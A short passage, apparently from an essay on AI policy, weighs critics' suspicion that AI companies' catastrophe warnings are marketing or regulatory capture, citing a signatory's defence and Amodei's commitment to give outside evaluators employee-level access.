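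The most cynical critics suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful or to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Romero reports that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing for that sale. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agrees with it and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said.

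O'Callahan can vouch only for people he knows, and a sincere executive can still propose rules that suit her company. Talking about present deaths instead of future generations won't reassure these critics, because they doubt the danger itself. Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees is a better answer, since it lets the evaluators check some of the company's claims about risk.
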